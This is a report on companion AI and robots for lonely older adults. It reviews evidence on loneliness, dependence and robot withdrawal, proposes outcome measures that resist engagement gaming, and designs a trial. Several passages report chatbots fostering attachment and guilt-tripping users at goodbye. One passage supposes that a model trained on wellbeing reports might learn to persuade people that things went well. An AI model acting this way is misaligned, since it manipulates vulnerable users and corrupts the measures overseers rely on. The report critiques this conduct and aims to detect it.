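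One interviewee accepted that a chatbot might refuse to give medical advice, and another thought criminal matters might call for firm limits. But interviewees wanted to decide for themselves when an emotional conversation was over. Shi and colleagues support giving users more of this control when there is no immediate danger, though they acknowledge that it could deepen users' reliance on the chatbot or delay professional help.

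People who had not sought out a companion were less enthusiastic. In *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) gave Amazon Echo Dot smart speakers to 13 people who lived alone in the American Midwest. After eight weeks, all 13 described the speaker mainly as a tool, and 12 said it hadn't changed their sense of social connection. They liked the alarms, the shopping lists and having a voice in the house, but the speaker couldn't keep a conversation going.

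Their loneliness scores still improved by 1.3 points on the three-item scale, slightly more than the gap between users and nonusers in Guangzhou. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers checked in every week.

In Singapore, 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, a talking chatbot with a cartoon avatar, for a single session. According to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*, those who found the conversation genuine and close were keener to use such a chatbot. Those who rated their health less positively were also keener, which was linked partly to lower life satisfaction. One session can't show dependence or any effect on loneliness, but the findings suggest that people who adopt a companion may already be worse off when they start.

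### Contact with other people

According to the University of Melbourne, New York's Office for the Aging says ElliQ is meant to complement human relationships rather than replace them. In a study by Satake et al. (2026), *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, 17 people in London tried a companion robot in focus groups, and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka had one at home for a week. Participants saw value in it for lonely people but worried that it would replace human contact, and a week is too short to find out whether it would.

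*A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period. Five women in Japan, aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, had a small talking robot called RoBoHoN at home for a year and a half. Most of what is known about changes in older users' contact with people comes from this case series and three other studies.

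| Study | Participants | What it recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murayama and Takase | 68 living alone, 4 weeks, randomized | Monthly contacts with friends and relatives | No detectable change |
| Care-robot study in Zhang and Qin | 60 living alone, 2 months, comparison group | Social isolation | Fell more with the robot |
| Tang and colleagues | 13 living alone, 8 weeks, no comparison group | Whether people felt more connected | No change for 12 |
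| Nagata and colleagues | 5 women, 18 months, no comparison group | Case notes | More family visits for one woman |

None of the four studies found that people saw less of others. But together they cover only 146 people, and only the first two had a comparison group. In the first, human operators wrote the robot's replies. The Guangzhou survey is also weak evidence, since its users may already have had few social ties when they turned to AI.

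The MIT Media Lab's *Investigating how usage of chatbots for social and emotional purposes affects loneliness* describes a one-month study of 225 people aged 65 and over to find out whether chatbots complement or compete with human relationships. No results seem to have been published. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 adults of no particular age group either chatted with Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. De Freitas reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on human relationships and that the word games were more habit-forming.

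The time people spend with ElliQ doesn't suggest that it takes time away from visitors. Fortune (2025) reports that New York's users averaged 28 minutes a day, five days a week. If they also had the 30 or so daily interactions reported earlier, each lasted about a minute on average. But people can start telling a device things they used to tell a friend or a daughter without spending much time on it, and none of the four studies reports whether participants did.

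Relatives may change their behavior too. A son who knows his mother has a robot for company might phone less often, though that change could take months. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, told Fortune that if caregivers retreat because of a chatbot, the technology isn't improving the person's wellbeing.

Some devices bring people together. One woman in the smart speaker study had a dance party with her son and grandson. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) describes robots in Canadian care homes that let relatives make video calls and move around the resident's room. A daughter used one to watch the sunset with her mother. More time on such a robot means more time with family, which is not true of a chatbot.

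Researchers could test whether a companion displaces human contact by taking it away from some of the people who already have one. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) describes such a trial with autistic children, whose families either kept using their robot or put it out of reach for eight weeks. *Beyond Usability* (2026) describes a similar eight-week study and reports that several children approached people more after losing the robot, while continued use reduced anxiety. A trial like this with older people could be informative, but it could also distress those who had come to rely on the device.

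### When the robot goes away

*Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023) describes what happened when researchers in Japan took back RoBoHoN robots they had lent to 13 people with cognitive decline. The participants were 83 years old on average, nearly all lived alone at home, and they had kept the robots for one to four months.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the 13 users' average agreement with "I feel lonely" rose from 1.77 when the robot left to 2.77 two months later. Nine said they had adjusted within a week, and one hadn't felt lonely at all. The other three took a month or more, and one was still lonely after two months. Her caregiver said she had been screaming more often, especially at night. Even so, none of the 13 regretted having had the robot.

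The researchers did not report how lonely participants were before the robot arrived. Participants may have ended up lonelier than before, or the robot may have helped and they then returned to where they started. Missing the robot is also not necessarily dependence, since people miss a friend who moves away. The study may understate the effect of losing the robot, because it excluded three people who bought the same kind when they had to return theirs.

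Two months after their last day with the robot, participants felt almost as close to it as they had on that day (4.62 compared with 4.69 out of 5). Closeness can therefore last without any use, at least when the product is no longer available.

In the 18-month study, all five women scored lower on the UCLA loneliness scale at the end than at the start, with the average falling from about 43 to 37. But the starting scores came after a two-month break that followed an earlier trial of the robot. If losing the robot had made the women lonelier, some of the later drop was recovery. Their scores also fluctuated, and Nagata and colleagues found no consistent psychological benefit.

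Companies can end a commercial service with less care than researchers end a project. Jibo, a home robot, told its owners that its servers would soon shut down. The Verge reported that nearly three months later, the owners still had no date and no word from the company that had bought the technology. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026), a review of research on bonds with robots, cites studies that reported widespread distress after companion apps closed or changed personality, though those studies had no comparison groups.

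How much it hurts to lose a device may depend on what other contact the person has. When the video-call robots were removed from the Canadian care homes, one resident said, "I have a friend and he left." Another didn't mind, because he could still call his family on the phone beside his bed.

### Dementia and consent

In the study of the 13 people who lost their robots, the participants and their relatives gave written consent. But a person with memory loss may agree to borrow a robot, forget that it is a loan and grow fond of it. Someone who doesn't remember that they can leave a study at any time is also less able to use that right.

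Small faults can matter more to these users too. When RoBoHoN stopped speaking, one woman with psychosis sometimes blamed an imaginary animal that she believed was persecuting her. Another woman became confused when the researchers replaced her robot with an identical-looking one, because the count of days since activation had reset to zero.

Philosophers disagree about whether encouraging such attachments is acceptable. *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* recounts Sparrow's 2002 argument that people gain much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is, and that designing robots that encourage this delusion is unethical. Others reply that a robot may be able to help only if people become attached to it, and that some deception is benevolent.

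Telling people that a robot is a machine may not prevent attachment. For *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris and colleagues studied residents of two retirement villages who met the humanoid robot Pepper over several weeks. Everyone who considered the robot deceptive was still moderately or highly attached to it. These residents were ageing normally, so a disclaimer would presumably do even less for someone who soon forgets it.

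Dependence is also harder to detect in people with dementia. People answering the Guangzhou questionnaire must judge whether they can limit their conversations, and the survey included only people able to consent and answer for themselves. Relatives may not notice a problem either. After the 13 people lost their robots, their own loneliness ratings rose by one point, while the ratings that relatives and staff gave on their behalf hardly changed.

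### A housebound person's choice

An 88-year-old who can't leave her flat and has outlived her friends might talk to a robot for five hours a day. She has little human contact for it to displace, and the alternative may be television. Berlinger made a similar point to Fortune about people who live alone and could go all day with no one to talk to. Fortune (2023) describes a blind 92-year-old in hospice care for whom ElliQ plays games and music. It would be cruel to ration her use because her total hours looked too high.

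Some signs of dependence may be reasonable in the 88-year-old's position. One of the Guangzhou statements is about feeling unsettled when the usual AI application is unavailable, but anyone would be unsettled by losing their main conversation partner. It would be more worrying if she wanted to stop and couldn't, or if she began turning away visitors she used to enjoy. The people interviewed in Singapore insisted that such decisions were theirs to make, and old age is no reason to overrule them.

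But her choice depends on what other people offer her. Berlinger worries that a good enough AI companion could become an excuse not to invest in older people's social lives. The agency that pays for the robot could also pay for a weekly visitor or transport to a day centre. If she had those and still preferred five hours with the robot, that would be strong evidence in its favor, but if nobody has offered them, her heavy use shows only that she prefers the robot to having no company.

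## Which outcome measures resist becoming engagement proxies?

The 88-year-old who talks to her robot for five hours a day would look like a success on a usage dashboard, and would probably score well on most connection metrics too. Finding out whether the robot is good for her requires a different measure, preferably one the maker can't improve just by getting her to talk longer.

No published standard sorts companion measures by how well they resist becoming engagement proxies. The five tests, the ratings in the table and the trial design below are this report's proposals. They respond to what went wrong at Facebook, OpenAI and elsewhere, but nobody has tried them on a real product.

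### Five tests

1. Can the measure improve while use falls?
2. Does someone without a stake in the result collect it, outside the product?
3. Does it count everyone assigned to the product, including those who quit?
4. Would the cheapest way to raise it help the user?
5. Does the gain last through a pause in use?

An outcome measure must be able to hold steady or rise when use falls, because a good companion sometimes leaves a person needing it less. If a woman joins a choir and talks to her robot half as much, a measure that always falls with use will record the change as a setback.

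Who collects the answers matters because people may not want to tell a robot they like that it hasn't helped, and a company that owns the results can decide which to publish. An outside assessor solves the second problem but only reduces the first, since people who are fond of the robot may still rate it too favorably.

Counting everyone who started stops a company from improving its results by losing its unhappiest users. If a man unplugs his robot in the second week, somebody should still phone him at the end and ask him the same questions as everyone else.

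Identifying the easiest way to raise a measure helps predict what will happen when a product team has to raise it by the end of the month, or when a training algorithm tries millions of small changes to raise it. The easiest way to raise interactions per day is to send more prompts. For visits from other people, it might be to send a neighbor a reminder, which is roughly what the measure is meant to encourage.

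Measuring outcomes during a pause in use separates a change in someone's life from the effect of having the product switched on. Requiring the benefit to last through the pause would be unfair, because a companion may be good company only while it is there, just as glasses help only while they are worn. A fairer requirement is that people on a pause do no worse than similar people who never had the product. Glasses would meet this requirement, but a companion that had crowded out someone's friends would not.

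### Twelve measures compared

In the table, "depends" means the answer varies with how someone runs the evaluation or, for the easiest route, with which shortcut is easiest. A lower score on the loneliness and dependence scales is an improvement.

| Measure | Can improve as use falls | Outsider collects it | Counts quitters | Cheapest route helps | Gain can outlast a pause | Likeliest way to game it |
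|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions per day | No | No | Depends | No | No | Have the product speak up more |
| Retention | No | No | Yes | No | No | Hold people back at goodbye, or define "active" loosely |
| Conversational depth | Depends | No | No | No | No | Ask probing questions that draw out distress |
| Self-rated closeness | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Yes | Have the product say it missed the user |
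| "It makes me less lonely" items | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | No | Ask fond users just after a chat |
| UCLA loneliness scale | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | Let the product substitute for people |
| LSNS-6 (social ties) | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | Arrange one token call a month per relative |
| WHO-5 (wellbeing) | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | Choose a cheerful fortnight for the survey |
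| Independently recorded human contact | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | Place calls that nobody wanted |
| Personal goals met | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | Steer people towards easy goals |
| Dependence scales | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | Make the product dull |
| Later endorsement of time spent | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | Flatter people, or ask only those who stayed |

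No measure passes every test. The questionnaires in the lower half do better than the usage figures, but a maker can bias the results of any questionnaire, however well respected, by having the robot read the questions aloud to its most satisfied owners.

A measure can include people who stop using a companion and still be a proxy for engagement. Retention counts people who quit, but it measures only whether users stay. Self-rated closeness can last through a pause in use, as it did among Japanese users after researchers took back their robots, but some of those users were lonely without them.

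The weakness of the UCLA scale is that a person may feel less lonely because the robot has replaced her sister's phone calls. Ruan and colleagues warn that even an unchanged loneliness score can hide fewer hours with loved ones, fewer people to call when ill, or less intimacy in the remaining relationships. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, a review of eight scales, adds that the papers behind the UCLA scale emphasize the quantity of a person's relationships. Someone who counts her robot as a relationship could therefore improve her score without seeing anyone. The scale is still the natural choice for comparison with other research, since about 64% of the studies in the review's database used it.

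The best protection against a companion AI replacing human contact is to record the contact that actually takes place. Companies will find it easier to report "contact encouraged", but that measure only counts prompts. A robot that suggested 20 times a day that a user call her daughter would score 20 whether or not they spoke.

Phone records, a visitors' book or sensors in the home could supply the real figure, if the person agrees to them. But a door sensor doesn't record whether a visitor was a grandchild or a plumber. Sensors also aren't fully independent of questionnaires. According to *Sensor-Based Assessment of Social Isolation and Loneliness in Older Adults*, researchers check sensor readings against scales such as the UCLA, which they use as the "ground truth". Asking people whether they had wanted the contact would also be sensible.

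A major advantage of personal goals is that users choose them. To keep the robot from persuading users to lower them, everyone in a trial, including the comparison group, should set goals before anyone knows who will get a robot.

Dependence scales should measure compulsion, exclusivity and lost autonomy rather than affection or hours of use, in line with the distinction Nguyen and colleagues draw between reliance and overreliance. *Beyond Chat* (2025), a framework for evaluating chatbots in supportive roles, suggests that being less willing to seek support elsewhere is another useful sign of dependence.

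Later endorsement means asking people some weeks afterwards whether they are glad they spent their time this way. It measures the reflective judgment that matters in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and it allows for the housebound woman who really does prefer her robot to the television. But people with few alternatives may endorse whatever they have, and people with memory loss may not remember the time they are judging.

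Low use is not in itself a success. A robot left in a cupboard doesn't make its owner dependent or take the place of other people, but it doesn't help its owner either. A company with a target for reducing use could meet it by making its product worse, which would leave a lonely person no better off.

### What a connection score would have to add

A company might reply that its connection score captures something these measures miss. That can be tested by checking whether the score has what psychologists call incremental validity, meaning that it improves a prediction beyond what easier-to-get information already provides. A company already has usage data, so its connection score adds something only if it predicts how people will fare later, holding the amount of use constant.

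The simplest check is a regression:

L₂ = a + b·L₁ + c·U + d·S

L₁ is a person's loneliness at the start, and L₂ is their loneliness some months later. U is how much they use the product, and S is their connection score. If d is clearly negative, then among people who started equally lonely and used the product equally, those with higher connection scores ended up less lonely. If d is close to zero, the company could drop the score, because it adds almost nothing to a prediction of later loneliness based on L₁ and U.

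A closeness score adds little to usage data if it largely repeats them, and the correlation of 0.88 between attitude and behavior in the Character.AI survey suggests it might. For example, if use and closeness each have a correlation of 0.20 with later improvement, use alone explains 4% of the variation in improvement. Adding closeness raises this to 4.3% if the correlation between use and closeness is 0.88, but to 6.2% if it is only 0.30. The overlap also makes it harder to estimate how closeness relates to improvement among people with the same level of use. At a correlation of 0.88, a study needs about 4.4 times as many people to estimate this as precisely as it could if use and closeness were uncorrelated.

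The regression has to hold both frequency and duration of use constant. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* linked the working relationship only to frequency. If a company controlled only for duration, closeness could therefore appear to predict an outcome just because it is correlated with frequency.

The closest published test, by Zhang and colleagues, found that companionship use helped to predict later use even with starting intensity held constant, but the outcome that matters here is later wellbeing. For wellbeing, the researchers fitted a separate model for each measure of engagement, so we can't tell from their results whether companionship or disclosure predicts anything beyond what intensity already does. Putting all three measures into one model would be an easy next step.

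Research on therapy software doesn't settle the question either. The review *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* describes studies that measured engagement by counting messages, and a study of the chatbot Wysa in which users' bond scores rose along with engagement. *The Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health Interventions for Serious Mental Illnesses* calls the evidence for a direct link between alliance and outcomes inconclusive. It suggests that a good alliance might work by getting people to use the program more.

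If that is right, d could be zero even though closeness helps, because holding use constant removes the path by which it helps. This is a fair objection to treating the regression as a test of cause and effect, but it doesn't make the score a useful measure. If closeness works only through use, the company would learn nothing from the score that it couldn't learn from the usage data, and someone would still have to check whether the extra use benefits people.

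Even a score that passes would be safer for monitoring than as a target.

### A trial that a buyer could use

Suppose a public agency wants to know whether a companion robot helps people over 65 who live alone. This reference proposes a six-month trial in which the agency randomly assigns people either to get a robot at the start or to join a holdout group that gets one after the trial. Murayama and Takase made a similar offer to their comparison group, who could borrow a BOCCO emo robot once the study ended. Promising people a robot later makes it easier to recruit them and makes waiting less disappointing.

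A university or another body with no financial interest would then interview everyone at the start and after three and six months. The interviewers shouldn't know who has a robot, and should ask people not to mention it until the end. This can't fully blind the results, because people rate their own loneliness and know whether they have a robot, but it would improve on the unblinded studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed. Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish their plan and commit to publishing the results whatever they are.

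The trial needs one primary outcome, and the best candidate is the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale at six months. With eight independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, a robot with no effect has a 34% chance of appearing to improve or worsen at least one. When interviewers ask about companionship, they should tell people not to count robots and chatbots.

Alongside loneliness, the trial would measure two safeguards, dependence and independently recorded human contact. An improvement in loneliness couldn't cancel out a failure on either. Before the trial, the agency should decide how large a loss of contact would be unacceptable, preferably after asking older people.

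Researchers can't compare dependence between the two main groups because the holdout group has no robot to depend on. This is one reason for including a pause. Researchers can still follow dependence over time among people with a robot, or compare it between two versions of the product.

Usage would be a process measure, which helps explain the result but doesn't count towards success. If loneliness didn't change, usage data would show whether the robots sat idle or people used them for hours to no effect, which are different problems for the maker. *Meaningful engagement*, a framework for digital treatments, recommends choosing usage measures by whether they predict a clinical outcome. In its example, scheduling an activity in an app may matter when viewing screens doesn't. For a companion robot, the equivalent might be how often someone used it to arrange a visit.

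A company can use the same design to test a single feature. For instance, it could switch off unprompted conversations for a random half of its users and see whether the other half are any less lonely six months later. That would be much more useful than knowing that the feature increased the number of interactions.

The holdout group shows whether a robot is better than no robot, but the agency may be choosing between a robot and a weekly phone call from a volunteer. Adding a third group that gets the call would make the trial 50% larger, which is worth it if the agency could afford either service.

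### The planned pause

The best model for a pause is a study of general-purpose assistants, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

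Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, or about one point on the UCLA scale if its standard deviation is 10. That group also reported more in-person interactions and social support, but mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Some participants asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the pause ended. By then the two-week group reported using AI less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in usage. Researchers should therefore measure usage with logs where they can.

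The drop in loneliness is striking because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. It doesn't predict what would happen to someone who uses a companion AI for company, since a pause would also take that company away. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the pause. Daily time with AI made no difference to how much the pause reduced loneliness, so on this evidence it is a poor guide to who would benefit from a break.

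Only 74% of the study's one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. The difference in pay may explain this, since people could earn $80 for staying off AI for two weeks but only $5.71 for a day. A trial of companions should pay both groups the same amount for answering the questions. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users.

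In the proposed trial, researchers would randomly choose half of the people with robots at six months and switch their robots off for four weeks, while the other half kept theirs on. Interviewers would then question everyone again, including the holdout group.

| Loneliness during the pause | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Stays below the holdout group's | The robot helped people change something that lasts |
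| Returns to the holdout group's level | The robot helps while it is on, as glasses do |
| Rises above the holdout group's | People lost something, perhaps other company, while they had it |
| Falls further | The robot was taking up time that people now spend with others |

A rise above the holdout group might reflect ordinary sadness at losing something pleasant. That sadness would fade, so the interviewers should ask again a few weeks later. The rise might also mean that people had let other relationships lapse. The contact records would help to distinguish between these explanations.

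Some people shouldn't take part in the pause, given how badly one user with cognitive decline in Japan took the loss of her robot. People who can't remember agreeing to a pause, or who would have nobody to talk to during it, should keep their robots on. Everyone else should be told about the pause before they join, have a number to call and be free to end it early. Medicine reminders should continue throughout.

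### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each group, before allowing for dropout, is

n = 2·(1.960 + 0.842)²·σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect. The value 1.960 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.842 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

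Murayama and Takase planned for a standard deviation of 10 and a difference of 7 points, which requires 2 × 7.85 × 100/49, or 33 people per group after rounding up. Their robot's actual effect was 3.1 points, which would require 2 × 7.85 × 100/9.61, or 164 people per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

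| Difference on the UCLA scale | People per group | Recruits per group if 20% drop out | People per group, adjusting for starting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 33 | 42 | 16 |
| 3.1 points | 164 | 205 | 82 |
| 1.5 points | 698 | 873 | 346 |

The last column shows how much researchers gain by adjusting for each person's starting score. *Hikikomori in the Middle East* cites a correlation of 0.71 between older people's UCLA scores on two occasions. Adjusting for the first score removes 0.71², or about half, of the unexplained variation in the second, so the trial needs about half as many people. The gain would be smaller if the correlation over six months were lower.

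Recruiting 205 people per group, or 410 in total, would still be wise, with the adjustment for starting scores kept as a safety margin. The 3.1-point effect comes from one small trial in which people wrote the robot's replies, so an autonomous robot may do less. If a fifth of the people with robots also give them up early and gain nothing, the average effect falls from 3.1 points to about 2.5, and the number needed per group without the adjustment rises from 164 to 256. With the adjustment, a trial with 164 people per group could detect an effect of about 2.2 points.

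The sample is large enough to include the pause. Splitting the 164 people with robots in half gives 82 per group, just enough to detect a 3.1-point difference with the adjustment.

The safeguard on human contact would be less precise. In the BOCCO emo trial, the margin of error was nearly eight contacts a month in either direction. If contact varies as much in the new trial, 164 people per group would narrow the margin to between three and four. The trial could therefore detect whether the robot reduced human contact by two visits a week, but it might miss a reduction of two a month.

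A trial of 410 people is large for this field. The Baycrest trial of ElliQ enrolled 54, enough to detect a difference of about 7.6 points if nobody dropped out. But 410 is small for a public programme. New York had placed roughly 750 ElliQ robots by March 2026. If it had randomized the order in which people received them, it could have run a trial of this size at little extra cost beyond the interviews.

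### How this compares with published proposals

Several researchers and commentators have proposed better measures of success, most of which pass some of the five tests. The measures differ in whether they assess people's lives or a chatbot's replies, and in how much they rely on short-term proxies for long-term outcomes.

Ruan and colleagues' flourishing metrics cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Return on Flourishing divides the change in flourishing by the resources spent. To be approved, a product with a positive return must also keep every dimension at or above an agreed threshold, cause no affected group an unacceptable loss, and do at least as well as feasible alternatives. The result must also hold up under different weights and assumptions. Ruan and colleagues also call for randomized trials in which one group abstains from AI.

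The safeguards in the proposed trial apply the same principle to far fewer outcomes. A company could hardly collect good data on all six dimensions for a tabletop robot, and the robot's effect on the planet is unlikely to decide whether an agency should buy it. Another drawback is that the ratio divides by cost, so a very cheap app that barely helps can score higher than an expensive service that helps a lot.

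The larger worry is the demand for fast metrics. Ruan and colleagues consider surveys too slow and costly for fast-moving organizations, and want proxies that can be tracked in real time. Most of the data a companion company gets in real time are usage data. Unless someone keeps checking these proxies against slower outcomes, the company could end up optimizing for engagement again and calling it flourishing.

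Anderson and colleagues want AI providers to offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Days or weeks later, providers would ask consenting users about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals, and give them established wellbeing questionnaires. They would repeat the evaluation after major updates, which matters because a trial's results may not apply to next year's model.

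These follow-ups are close to two of the better measures in the table, goals met and later endorsement. But the people who choose such a mode and agree to answer questions are self-selected, and the provider would be asking about its own product. Anderson and colleagues would also use the answers for training, once someone has validated them. A model trained this way might learn to make people report less regret, perhaps by persuading them that things had turned out well. Catching this would still require an independent trial.

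CoMPASS, by Singh and colleagues, tests chatbots before anyone is harmed. One AI model plays a user who becomes steadily more attached to the chatbot, and two other models rate each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (encourages the attachment). The researchers look for behavior such as the chatbot accepting that it has feelings, taking over the user's decisions or endorsing itself as a replacement for people. They ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models that were available free in April 2026.

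Six of the eight models encouraged the simulated users significantly more when those users pressed for attachment in every way at once. The two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude models. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model from xAI. One Grok model told a user to come to it first because it was always there and needed no appointments.

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them. The main judge was itself a Claude model, but the other, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, put the eight models in almost the same order. The two judges' results still differed in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, including seven where they differed on whether pressure improved or worsened a model's behavior. No human raters checked either judge.

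CoMPASS does not reward increased use, and outsiders can run it cheaply after every update. But it scores replies, so it can't show whether anyone is less lonely. The easiest way to get a good score may be to respond coldly whenever a user becomes emotional, which made some of the older people interviewed in Singapore feel rejected. The oldest simulated user is only 58. The benchmark would work best as a screen before a trial, to keep the worst versions out of people's homes.

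*Beyond Chat* takes a more conventional approach. It lists duration and frequency of use among its long-term measures, alongside progress, emotional wellbeing and dependency, because duration and frequency show whether people keep using a system or abandon it. That is worth knowing, but listing usage with the outcomes risks letting a manager pick whichever measure is rising.

The four-layer scheme from 倔牛聊陪伴AI, designed for older people's AI companions, avoids some of this by separately measuring usage, whether the AI understood the person and used its memory correctly, how the person really felt, and long-term changes in their life. Under the scheme, a user's liking for the product doesn't excuse serious failures, such as inventing experiences, putting emotional pressure on the user, or getting wrong whether someone is alive or dead.

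The proposed trial covers three of these layers but not the quality of the conversation, where the scheme is stronger. A robot could reduce average loneliness by three points and still ask a few widows how their husbands are. Neither the UCLA scale nor a record of phone calls is likely to reveal that. Outside reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the trial's conversations for such failures, with the users' consent.

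## Could buyers and regulators require better measures?

Public agencies and health plans could require better measures now by writing them into their contracts. Legislators have mostly restricted particular ways of keeping people in conversation rather than requiring better measures, and American states have limited these restrictions almost entirely to child users. A company that judges its robot for older people by a connection score based on how much they use it would break few of these rules.

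### Who pays, and what they see

*Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a report from Fudan University by Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026), argues that companion apps prolong sessions to win paying customers, collect data, and earn money from advertising or subscriptions. This doesn't describe every app, since the audit of farewells found one that never tried to keep people talking, but the incentive is real and its strength depends on who pays.

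| Source of income | Effect of another hour of use | Who decides whether to keep paying | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | More chances to show ads | Advertisers | Audience size and response to ads |
| Subscription | No extra fee, but active users are less likely to cancel | Usually the user | Their own experience |
| Fixed fee from a public agency | No extra fee, but idle robots make renewal harder to defend | The agency | Usage reports, surveys, clients' stories |
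| Fixed fee from a health plan | No extra fee, unless use improves the plan's costs or quality scores | The plan | Engagement, screenings, wellbeing reports, its own medical claims |

A maker paid a fixed fee has no immediate reason to prolong a conversation, and longer conversations use more of its computing power. But it still needs the contract renewed, and whoever decides that doesn't live with the robot.

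Suppose a maker rents 500 robots to an agency at $60 a month each, or $360,000 a year. If a report showing more use raises the chance of renewal from 70% to 80%, it adds $36,000 in expected revenue, or about 20 cents per robot per day. The maker could get that report just by having the robots speak up more often. These figures are invented, but the incentive exists wherever an agency treats use as proof of value.

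On its page for health-care organizations, ElliQ's maker lists interactions per day with the robot under "Real Impact on Health & Wellbeing", next to loneliness and quality of life. It also reports that 81.83% of users rate the robot as highly trustworthy and 96% report improved wellbeing, and it quotes Greg Olsen, whose agency places the robots in New York, saying that "the data speaks for itself". However, New York's best-known result seems to come from a survey that did not measure loneliness at the start. An agency that has publicly praised a programme also has little reason to look for a less flattering number.

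Health plans have reasons besides engagement to buy a robot. The same page advertises help with HEDIS, a set of measures that includes whether members get recommended care, and CAHPS, a family of surveys about patients' experience. Medicare pays private plans bonuses for quality ratings that draw on both. This weakens the incentive to maximize engagement, because a robot can guide someone through a two-question depression screening in a minute. But a completed screening shows only that somebody asked the questions, and the person may be just as depressed afterwards.

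Usage reports are still useful for finding robots that nobody uses. A buyer could set a low minimum, such as one conversation a week, and have a person phone anyone who falls below it. The buyer would ignore use above the minimum when deciding whether to renew the contract, so the maker would gain nothing by raising use from 30 interactions a day to 50.

LeadingAge, an American association of nonprofit providers of aging services, advises care providers to start with a small group of people who are likely to benefit, involve staff and families, and be willing to stop if the tool isn't helping. This is sensible for a first trial, particularly the willingness to stop. But LeadingAge suggests judging success by whether people feel "more connected, more engaged, or more supported", and a talkative robot could make people feel more engaged without making them feel more connected or supported.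 Results from people chosen because they are likely to benefit also can't show how well the robot would work for everyone else.

### Paying for results

An agency buying a companion AI could withhold part of the fee unless users become less lonely. But if it paid for each person who improved, it would reward the maker for finding people who were going to improve anyway.

Suppose the agency pays $100 for every point by which a person's score falls on the 20-item UCLA scale. The maker recruits people who are 20 points, or two standard deviations, lonelier than average. If scores six months apart have a correlation of 0.7, these people would on average be only 14 points above the mean six months later, even without a robot. The maker would collect $600 per person even if the robot did nothing. That 6-point fall is about twice the effect that the BOCCO emo robot had in the Tokyo trial.

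The maker might not have to do this deliberately, because programmes naturally look for the loneliest people. LeadingAge cites a feasibility study of an AI voice companion in post-acute and long-term care, in which people with more severe depressive symptoms improved more than those with milder ones, by an average of 5.7 points on a 27-point scale. Natural recovery could produce the same pattern, and LeadingAge notes that the researchers want larger, controlled studies.

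The agency can avoid paying for natural recovery by randomizing who gets a robot first and paying only for the difference between that group and those still waiting. It should also choose the participants itself and count those who quit. The bonus would depend on the two safeguards in the trial proposed earlier.

Even then, luck would affect the payment. With 164 people per group and an adjustment for starting scores, a robot with a true effect of 3 points would produce estimates between about 1.5 and 4.5 in 95% of trials. At $100 a point, the maker could get anywhere from $150 to $450 per person for the same robot. This is a good reason to keep the bonus small compared with the fixed fee. Another is that, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a large reward for one measured result draws effort away from everything else.

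Independent measurement also costs money. Interviewing 410 people three times would cost $123,000 at an assumed $100 per interview. That is about 23% of a year's fees for 750 robots at $60 a month, but more than three times a year's fees for 50. Small agencies would have to share a trial or rely on someone else's. Agencies wouldn't need to repeat the trial every year, though a major software update would be a reason to check again.

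### American laws protect children first

Legislators have moved quickly on companion chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Ten of the laws passed this year have specific provisions for minors. JCOTS attributes the focus on children partly to a White House order that discouraged burdensome state AI laws but exempted child safety.

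The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has the longest list of "manipulative engagement techniques". It covers reminding users to return for companionship, excessive praise meant to prolong use, simulated loneliness or guilt when someone wants to leave, and encouraging users to rely exclusively on the chatbot for emotional support. Several replies in the farewell audit would qualify. But the list applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors.

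Older adults get the law's general protections. The operator must have a protocol for suicidal users and must disclose that the companion isn't human at the start of an interaction and every three hours while it continues. The law exempts simple voice assistants, but only if they don't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to elicit an emotional response, so the law probably applies to ElliQ. The law doesn't define an interaction, and read literally, it would require ElliQ to disclose that it is artificial up to 50 times a day.

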